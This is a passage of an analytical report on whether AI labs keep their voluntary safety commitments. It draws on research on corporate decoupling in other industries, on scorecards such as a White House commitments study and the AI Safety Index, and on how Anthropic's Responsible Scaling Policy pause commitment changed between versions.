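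Suppose instead that legislators amend the bill to meet the lab's stated objection, and the lab still rejects it. Perhaps 70 of the 100 strategic labs would do that, but only 10 of the 100 principled ones. Starting again from even odds, the chance that the lab is strategic rises to 70 in 80, or about 88 percent. If the lab accepts the amended bill, that chance falls to 25 percent, because 30 strategic labs and 90 principled ones would accept it.

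These results depend on the ratio between the two rates. The estimate is 88 percent only if principled labs rarely reject an amended bill, which holds only if the amendment fixes the problem. If the drafting were clumsy and 40 principled labs rejected it, the estimate would be 64 percent. The lab and the bill's sponsor will probably disagree about how good the drafting is, so an outsider has to read the amendment to judge it.

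### Seven tests

The economics above suggests seven tests for telling principled disagreement from strategic backsliding. The list was compiled for this report. A lab's result on any one test does not prove that its reasons were good or bad.

1. Did the lab object before the promise began to cost it anything? Time inconsistency leads one to expect objections just as a promise starts to bind, so an objection already on record is more believable. A strategic lab with foresight could publish vague reservations early and pick them up when it needs them. A principled lab might object late because nobody had applied the rule closely until a model came near the threshold, but it should then be able to say what it learned.

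2. Are its reasons specific enough to be wrong? Nobody can refute a statement that "the landscape has changed". Biologists can check a claim that a test flags models no more helpful than a textbook. Schelling observed that a negotiator who has to retreat looks for a "rationalized reinterpretation" of the original commitment, and general reasons leave more room for one. Some companies give no reasons. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), some appear to have weakened commitments without explanation. Detail isn't proof of sincerity, though, since a lab can commission an accurate technical critique of a rule it dislikes for commercial reasons. And a principled lab may have to keep quiet about details that would help someone build a weapon.

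3. Does it offer a substitute of similar strength? A lab that shares a bill's aim but dislikes its method should be able to suggest another method. The easiest way to fake this is to propose something that has no chance of happening, such as an international treaty in place of a state law. A principled lab may have nothing to offer if it believes that no reliable safeguard exists yet, or that the bill is aimed at a danger that isn't real.

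4. Does it take the same position before every audience? Outsiders can compare what a lab tells legislators, investors, its own staff and the press. A disciplined company can keep its story straight and leave the lobbying to a trade association. An honest one can contradict itself if, as Brunsson described, separate departments do the talking and the deciding.

5. Has it accepted costs for its position? This is Spence's condition, and the cheap delay in the table shows how a lab can fake it. A principled lab can fail simply because its beliefs and its interests have always agreed, so it has never had an occasion to pay for them. A small lab may also be unable to afford a gesture that a rich one would barely notice.

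6. Will it let outsiders judge? Schelling points out that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, since an honest person can call in a reputable doctor or show audited accounts. Organizations that run on mutual good faith tend to avoid inspection even when they have nothing to hide, so a refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. A principled lab may also doubt that an evaluator is competent or can keep a secret. A strategic lab can seem open by choosing a friendly evaluator, limiting what it can see, or keeping control of what it publishes.

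7. Does the objection end when someone meets it? In the example above, this told the outsider far more than the original opposition did. A strategic lab can protect itself by choosing an objection that no legislator could meet, or by endorsing a bill once it is certain to pass. A principled lab may have had several objections and mentioned only the main one, or the amendment may have created a new fault. Labs can avoid that misunderstanding by listing all their objections at the start.

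The tests overlap, so passing all seven doesn't provide seven independent pieces of evidence. A lab with a capable communications department could pass the tests on reasons and consistency without changing what it does. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats this as a question of how hard it is to send a signal without performing the corresponding act, and also considers how signals can lose their meaning as people respond to perverse incentives. If legislators start to reward specific reasons, labs will write more specific reasons. The tests on accepting a real loss and dropping an objection should hold up better, because a lab that supports an amended bill only for appearances has still supported it.

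### Mixed and mistaken motives

Few labs will act purely on principle or purely out of strategy. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A commentary from Fudan University interprets chief executive Dario Amodei's account of that support as partly a message to investors about the company's head start on compliance. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and also see a business advantage in it.

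Pressure can also work in the other direction. The newsletter post *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, by andreisavine, quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that "the pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible." Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment the same month. The remark makes it hard to believe that commercial pressure played no part, though it doesn't establish why Anthropic dropped the commitment.

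When a lab has both principled and commercial reasons to object, it helps to ask whether it would still have objected if doing so had been against its commercial interests. Nobody can observe this directly, so the closest evidence is a case, such as an earlier launch or a different bill, in which the lab held to the same principle to its own disadvantage.

Leaders may not know whether their own disagreement with a safety commitment is sincere or self-interested. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to find an argument convincing because one wants its conclusion to be true. A chief executive with a model ready to launch will read a paper on the flaws of a safety test more generously than a paper on its strengths, and may be sincerely persuaded. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a bargaining tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. Evidence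 of sincerity, such as private emails that match public statements, therefore shows that leaders aren't lying, but not that they would keep the belief if it went against their interests. A lab worried about its own motivated reasoning could let someone with no stake in the launch decide whether an objection is good enough to suspend a promise, and commit to that arrangement before it has a model to launch.

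## What studies of other industries found

To measure decoupling, researchers need a promise specific enough to check and a record of what the company did afterwards. Few industries have both. Most of the good studies cover American finance and environmental regulation, where companies must file figures with the government whether or not they promised anything. On average, unenforced promises changed little. Some companies kept them anyway, and the studies give some idea of which ones.

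### Buybacks that companies announced and didn't make

A company can return money to its investors by buying back its own shares. The board first approves a plan that sets how many shares the company may buy, and the share price usually rises when the company announces the plan. The plan doesn't set a date, and the company may buy only a few of the shares or none. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 buyback plans, up from 148 in the previous five years.

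Westphal and Zajac found that in a year when a buyback plan was open, companies bought an average of 9 percent of the shares they could have bought under it. Companies didn't usually catch up later. Their earlier plans had left an average of 57 percent of the authorized shares unbought.

Westphal and Zajac found that companies whose chief executives had more power over the board bought back fewer of the shares they had announced. They rated a chief executive's power as high if, for example, the chief executive also chaired the board and most directors had joined during the chief executive's tenure. Companies also bought back less if they shared a director with companies that had neglected their own buyback plans, perhaps because executives learned from one another that they could announce a plan without carrying it out. Companies that had failed to carry out an earlier incentive plan for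 their chief executive bought back less too, so neglect seems to carry over from one policy to another.

These effects were real but small. A typical difference in the chief executive's power (one standard deviation) went with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year, against the average of 9. There are also innocent reasons for not buying, such as a lawsuit or a price war that uses up the cash. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events strike more or less at random, so they wouldn't cluster in companies with powerful chief executives. That is a good defense of the average result, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular company had a good reason. And a buyback plan gives a company permission to buy, which is weaker than a promise to do so. (The wording of xAI's safety framework is similarly permissive.)

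Investors mostly didn't punish companies for empty announcements. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used ten years of data from over 400 corporations to study long-term incentive plans, which are meant to tie executives' pay to performance. In 54 percent of these plans, the company never granted any shares. Stockholders still reacted well to these symbolic adoptions, and companies that made them were less likely to face other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board, so an empty policy can do harm by making a better one less likely.

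### Responsible Care

The best-studied voluntary safety program is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls also found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's accidents hurt careful companies too. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, unsafe or unable to control themselves.

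*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members committed to ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, on subjects from preventing pollution to planning for emergencies with nearby communities. The codes governed companies' practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the industry association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but at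 the time of the study it had never done so.

Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for an Australian research council, identified collective action problems in the program. A better reputation for the industry helps every company, including those that spend nothing to earn it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguished this free riding from adverse selection, in which dirty companies may join to hide among clean ones, and moral hazard, in which members may stop trying once they have joined.

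King and Lenox could test for the last two because large American plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies. Because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, they gave a chemical more weight if a smaller spill of it requires an emergency response. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

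Members had dirtier plants than non-members of similar size and type when the program began. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so many members could have truthfully advertised large cuts. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

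King and Lenox's evidence against the claim that Responsible Care helped is stronger than their evidence that it made members worse. Members improved significantly more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. This second test relies on little data, because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The study covers only routine toxic releases, though the codes also dealt with accidents, transport and worker safety.

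In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of Responsible Care with data up to 2001. In the first, members' plants had about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program. In the second, taking part reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. The accident result assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution pushed companies to join but didn't affect accidents in any other way. If the same pressure also made managers more careful, the result overstates the program's effect. Still, both results could be right. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people, so members had more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution code.

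The trade association eventually tightened Responsible Care. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a single management system and added a mandatory security program that third parties would verify, according to a defense of the program in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing for the trade press, called the change to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable" for a program that may have begun as a way to avoid regulation. King believes the research helped bring about the change, and in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report as crediting the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

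These studies can't show whether certification reduced pollution, because their data end too early. Certifying a management system should reduce policy-practice decoupling, but it would do less about means-ends decoupling, which the original codes did nothing to prevent.

### Early and late joiners

Companies that sign an agreement at the start seem to differ from those that sign later. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2009) examines Climate Challenge, a program that American electric utilities and the Department of Energy set up in the mid-1990s to reduce greenhouse gases. The Clinton administration was considering emission limits with tradable credits, and the utilities' trade association wanted to show that these were unnecessary. Each utility chose its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. Utilities faced no penalty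 for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

Of the 132 utilities in the sample, 62 joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to fall into each group, from factors such as its size and its state's politics. They then tested whether these probabilities predicted how much carbon dioxide the utility released per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Overall, participants did no better than non-participants. The early joiners did significantly better, but the late joiners didn't.

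The size of the early joiners' advantage is hard to believe. In the paper's example, a utility that joins early cuts its emissions from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a fall of 70 percent. The paper reports this as a 14.1 percent decrease, which is the 70 percent divided evenly over five years. Utilities in the sample generated more than three-quarters of their power from fossil fuels, and they could hardly have changed that in five years. The model also predicts the level of emissions in each year rather than the change, so part of the difference may predate the program. The finding that early joiners did better is more reliable than any estimate of how much better.

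It's also doubtful that joining early caused the difference. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on cases before regulators. They were more prominent in their markets and more likely to belong to the trade association. They had spent more on pollution controls before joining, while late joiners had spent less than the utilities that never joined. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined Climate Challenge. Such criticism gives companies a reason to sign an agreement, but it stops once they sign.

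The same thing happened with incentive plans for chief executives. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that early adopters were more likely to use the plans to align executives' interests with shareholders', while later adopters may have wanted them mainly for appearances. The companies that signed the White House's AI commitments in 2023 show a similar pattern, which the next section describes. In each case, early adoption is probably best read as a clue about what kind of company it was and how much pressure it was under at the time, which may have changed since.

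### Inspectors, penalties and campaigners

King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with a program that seems to have worked much better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and raise standards. The institute had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which one scholar called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to detect wrongdoing. They offer this as a hypothesis, since the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

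A study of American factories under the Clean Air Act gives better evidence on what inspection does. The EPA offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations and report them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to see which factories improved after committing to police themselves. Factories under heavy surveillance by regulators were more likely to follow through, but those with a poor record of compliance, which regulators would most like to reform, were less likely to. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

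Short and Toffel also found that factories were more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This can be reconciled with King and Lenox, who blame the failure of Responsible Care on a lack of sanctions, because the two studies are about different threats. A company that promises something because a regulator is threatening it may lose interest once the threat goes away, whereas a penalty for breaking the promise lasts as long as the promise does. A more basic problem is that regulators choose whom to inspect, so heavily inspected factories may differ from the rest in ways that the data don't capture.

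Scrutiny also affects how honestly companies report. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) studied selective disclosure, in which a company publishes a lot of environmental data but leaves out its most damaging impacts. For 4,750 companies from 45 countries, they compared the share of relevant indicators each company disclosed with the share of its total environmental damage those indicators covered. A company that reported eight out of ten kinds of pollution would score badly if the missing two caused most of the damage. The most damaging companies were less selective than others, especially in countries where companies faced more scrutiny. The damage figures were partly estimates, since nobody can observe what a company leaves out, and the study measured how candidly companies reported their pollution, not whether they reduced it.

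Campaigners can sometimes get results from a promise even when its maker didn't mean it. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) examined 153 countries between 1976 and 1999 and found that governments that ratified human rights treaties didn't generally treat people better afterwards, and some treated them worse. But governments behaved better in countries with more ties to international nongovernmental organizations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that the treaties made human rights a legitimate demand, which activists could then use against governments that had signed without intending to comply. Countries with more of these ties also differ from others in many other ways, so the study can't establish that activists made the difference.

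Its measure of repression, which is based on yearly reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, has also been criticized. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that these monitors had become stricter over time, so a government that treated people better could receive the same score as before. After correcting for this, Fariss found that countries that ratified the convention against torture did tend to behave better. Watchdogs who track AI labs could make the same mistake if they get better at finding faults and then compare this year's count with last year's.

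### How far the results apply to AI labs

These studies would be hard to repeat on AI labs because there are so few labs. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, most of them outside Responsible Care. METR found twelve companies with safety frameworks at the end of 2025. If six of those twelve were open to outside inspection, and five of the six kept a certain promise while only two of the others did, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. There is also hardly a comparison group, since almost every leading lab has made some kind of safety promise. Outsiders therefore have to rely on evidence about particular labs, helped by what happened in larger industries.

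AI also has no standard measure of harm comparable to pounds of arsenic released. Regulators, companies and critics could disagree about Responsible Care and still use the same emissions reports, which had started two years before the program did. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could do a study like theirs in most other industries, because American chemical plants are among the most closely measured in the world. Labs' published test results don't provide a shared measure, since each lab picks many of its own tests. Counting disasters wouldn't work well either. King and Lenox left accidents out of their study because they are too rare to be of much use in judging a single firm, and the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent should be rarer still.

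The results on accidents at chemical plants make it harder to draw a pessimistic lesson for AI. Responsible Care may have prevented accidents even though it did not reduce pollution, and severe risks from AI resemble explosions more than routine emissions. But a chemical company suffers much of the damage when its plant explodes. If someone used a lab's model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the lab, and the damage could far exceed what the lab could pay. Labs probably have a strong interest in preventing failures that would embarrass them or upset customers, but a weaker interest in preventing the worst failures.

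Fast change also makes an AI lab's record harder to interpret. A buyback plan names a number of shares, which means the same thing five years later. To keep their measure consistent, King and Lenox used only the 246 chemicals that stayed on the EPA's list throughout. Over a similar period, AI labs would replace their models many times and rewrite most of the tests. A researcher who found that a lab's results had improved would struggle to tell whether the lab had become safer or the test had become easier for it. A good record also goes out of date sooner, as the early utilities' records might have if they had switched to a new kind of power station every few months.

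The findings about conditions probably transfer better than the measurements, because the conditions depend on incentives that labs share with other companies. Labs resemble the nuclear utilities in that there are few of them and an accident at one would hurt the rest. But labs compete fiercely, whereas the utilities barely competed with each other, and a regulator with its own inspectors could shut the utilities down. SB 53 lets California penalize a company that breaks its word, which the Department of Energy could not do under Climate Challenge, but each lab still sets its own target, as the utilities in that program did. The Clean Air Act results suggest that much will depend on whether officials inspect labs often enough for a careless one to expect to be caught.

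## Scorecards built from public disclosures

Government inspectors don't yet examine frontier labs the way they examine factories, so outsiders often use scorecards to compare labs. To make one, researchers split a broad promise into indicators, which are narrower questions they can answer from evidence. They decide what evidence counts, look for it and add up the results. Each step involves judgment, and the choice of evidence probably matters most. If researchers use only what companies publish, a lab that did the work but published nothing about it gets the same mark as a lab that did nothing.

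### How 16 companies scored on their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 if they didn't. They used only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

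OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with four points, or 13 percent. The average was 53.3 percent, according to the results in the published conference paper. (The paper's abstract gives 54, and other versions give 52 or 53, but 53.3 matches the individual scores, which add up to 256 of 480 possible points.)

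Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The results section gives a higher average of 22.9 percent. Judging by the detailed scores, that figure probably includes the three security points Palantir received by default because the researchers didn't consider it a frontier developer. The lower figure leaves those points out. Default points matter more for the promise to mark AI-generated images and audio, where the average was 92 percent. Half the companies made no such models and received all four points by default, which equals Apple's total score across all the commitments.

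Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, higher than the 45 percent average for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. These are largely the same finding, because all six forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37 percent, below the September average.

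Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would fit the evidence on early joiners in other industries. But the forum's members also include some of the world's largest companies, which have more staff to write and publish documents. Membership also raised scores directly, because the researchers counted it as evidence of sharing information. It could add as many as two points, or about 7 of the 33 percentage points separating members from the other companies.

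Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. They would have agreed about half the time if they had assigned 1s and 0s at random in roughly the final proportions. The whole team settled the 117 disagreements, about seven per company, which often arose because the commitments were ambiguous. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic is well within that uncertainty, but its 21-point lead over Apple isn't.

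### Scoring a single indicator

Signatories promised the White House "a robust insider threat detection program" to stop employees from stealing or leaking model weights. The program was supposed to match the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. To score this promise, Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had such a program for its models or AI services.

Anthropic got a 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk program. OpenAI got a 0, with the explanation "No evidence found". The same entry cites a news report that OpenAI was hiring someone to investigate its own employees, but the researchers had excluded news reports from the scoring. Nvidia and Salesforce also got 0. Both offer customers tools for detecting insider threats, but neither had clearly stated that it used them to protect its own AI systems. The researchers found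 nothing relevant for Adobe and several others.

These zeros cover quite different situations. OpenAI may well have had a program, or been setting one up. Nvidia and Salesforce had the means to run one, and perhaps did. Outsiders can't tell whether Adobe had one. Anthropic's 1 is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers confirmed that a policy mentioned a program but couldn't check whether the program would catch a thief. The scoring criterion omitted the word "robust", which was in the White House text.

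### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and draws on more kinds of evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. It published the Summer 2026 edition in July, and that edition was still the latest on its website at the start of December. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, so the index does not cover later events such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The evidence included company documents, news articles, research papers, test results and a survey of the companies.

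The institute arranged this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area from A to F. They decided how much weight to give each indicator, and gave written reasons. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the overall results, the results for two of the six areas, and which companies answered the survey, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. "Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for AI that could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival.

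| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | No |
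| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F | No |

OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the drop means little because the scores suggest that a C+ starts at 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02.

Each of the top three labs got its best grade for sharing information and its worst for existential safety. This could mean that they would rather publish documents than solve the hardest problems. It could also mean that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, in which case even a lab that tried hard would get a poor grade.

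The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Companies that work harder on safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, but the survey also let respondents earn credit for practices they hadn't published. The index can't separate these explanations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest in the previous edition partly to limited disclosure.

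Under the heading "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior", the Future of Life Institute reports in its index that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pause commitments, which the next section examines.

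Comparing words with conduct is a better test of credibility than counting documents. It also turned up conduct that Wang and colleagues' method would have missed, such as the "questionable military engagements" for which the reviewers criticized Anthropic. But the finding about rhetoric is the panel's judgment, not a measurement, and it covers only conduct that outsiders could see. A lab that lobbies against a safety bill may still test its models carefully.

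### Silence, open models and worried reviewers

The most serious objection to these scorecards is that they count a lack of disclosure as failure. Companies made eight promises to the White House but agreed to publish information under only one, on what their systems can and cannot do. They also have good reason not to describe exactly how they guard their model weights, because a thief could use the description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence.

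They reply that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly and have spoken in favor of transparency. A company can also raise its own score by publishing more. At least one company met each indicator on weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something about it without giving much away. This is a good argument that companies should publish more, but it doesn't make a score of zero evidence that a company left its weights unguarded.

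A company may also score zero on something it never promised to do. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4. For later signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a fairly small model that the commitments may not have covered.

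Mistral's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes this approach, because the businesses that use its models can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that open models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else."

Mistral's complaint is partly fair when applied to indicators designed for closed models. In the White House study, for example, Meta scored zero on weight security, although it was giving away the weights of its Llama models and the commitment covered only "proprietary and unreleased" ones. But the Future of Life Institute's main recommendations to Mistral were to publish a safety framework, explain its governance, engage with extreme risks and do better on safety benchmarks. A developer of open models can do all of that, and Mistral could also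 have answered the survey. In addition, controls that a business adds for its own use don't stop other people from downloading the model and misusing it.

The index's reviewers may also be too pessimistic. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several panelists share its concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned about AI at a United Nations conference the week the index came out. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers who think the whole industry is reckless will give low grades. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether one or two people pulled the averages down.

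People who study a danger closely often worry about it, so the panel's views don't disqualify it. Those views probably affect how strictly it grades more than how it ranks the companies. They should matter most in existential safety. Without that area, Anthropic's other five letter grades average about 2.8, which would raise its C+ to a B−, but the top three companies would stay in the same order, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

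### When a low score shows a missing practice

A lab can monitor for theft of its model weights without telling anyone, but a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, is useful only if outsiders know about it. A zero for bug bounties is therefore better evidence that the practice is missing than a zero for weight security. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the White House commitment to reward such reports, and the average score was 34 percent. But one of the eight was Cohere, which had an invitation-only bounty but published too little about it to satisfy the researchers.

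Scorecards can also expose a company that gives itself too much credit. Salesforce counted its bug bounty toward the commitment without stating that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information on risks, but it was referring to material it had already made public. Wang and colleagues accepted neither claim, though they still gave Meta points for sharing information, largely because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about it. Other labs should do the same, because such a page gives critics specific claims to check, but it is weak evidence that a lab is sincere, since an insincere lab could write one almost as easily.

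High scores can also mislead. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scorecards can also seldom show whether a safeguard works, because that takes direct testing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported tests in which the safeguards of two of four leading models broke for under $300 each.

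Repeated scoring also gives companies a reason to improve whatever is easiest to improve. The Future of Life Institute publishes recommendations that it says would raise companies' scores "with relatively modest effort". For several companies, these include publishing a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, but a company could publish either and then ignore it. Other recommendations would change who makes decisions and be harder to fake. For example, the institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks.

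The institute intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Wang and colleagues cite somewhat better evidence from an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights. In 2024 a researcher named Kogen reviewed that index's internal documents and interviewed people at companies and campaign groups. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Such information would help campaigners press AI labs to explain themselves, but the finding is weaker evidence that labs would change what they do.

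## How the labs rewrote their pause commitments

Scorecards record what a lab had promised and published by a certain date. Outsiders can see how a promise changed by comparing successive versions of the lab's safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best place to start because it is the oldest framework and Anthropic keeps earlier versions online. Its February 2026 revision also started a long public argument about whether the company had broken a promise, and some Anthropic staff took part.

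### Anthropic's pause commitment before 2026

The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's early models needed only ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 required stronger defenses against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, and it applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher mostly undefined and planned to define them later.

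In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic used the words "we commit to pause". It would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing new ones, if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The exception was narrow. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. (Both work at GovAI, a research group, but wrote in their own names.)

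In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned this exception into a much broader escape clause, which appears as a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The clause applies if another developer has passed, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

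The 2024 version also loosened the rules on testing. In its notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the old one led to rushed work. Three days hardly matter and the explanation is plausible, but a lab can also respond to a more serious lapse by relaxing the rule and giving a reason.

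Outside the footnote, the pause commitment still looked firm in 2025. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would find interim measures that gave the same assurance or withdraw the model from use. If it couldn't secure the weights, it would delete them. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. But nobody outside the company could hold it to the commitment. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough and settled ambiguities in the text. They also proposed any changes, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

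Anthropic narrowed its security requirements on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Before that, the only attackers the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded from the insiders it had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Those are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the abilities and threats at the ASL-3 level didn't warrant protection against them.

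Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, has said staff disagreed about whether the original standard covered such employees, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both points may be right, but Anthropic had defined in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, and it corrected that definition only when the standard was about to take effect and become expensive.

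### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Weeks before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" to have adequate safeguards in place before training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removed that language in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24.

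| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
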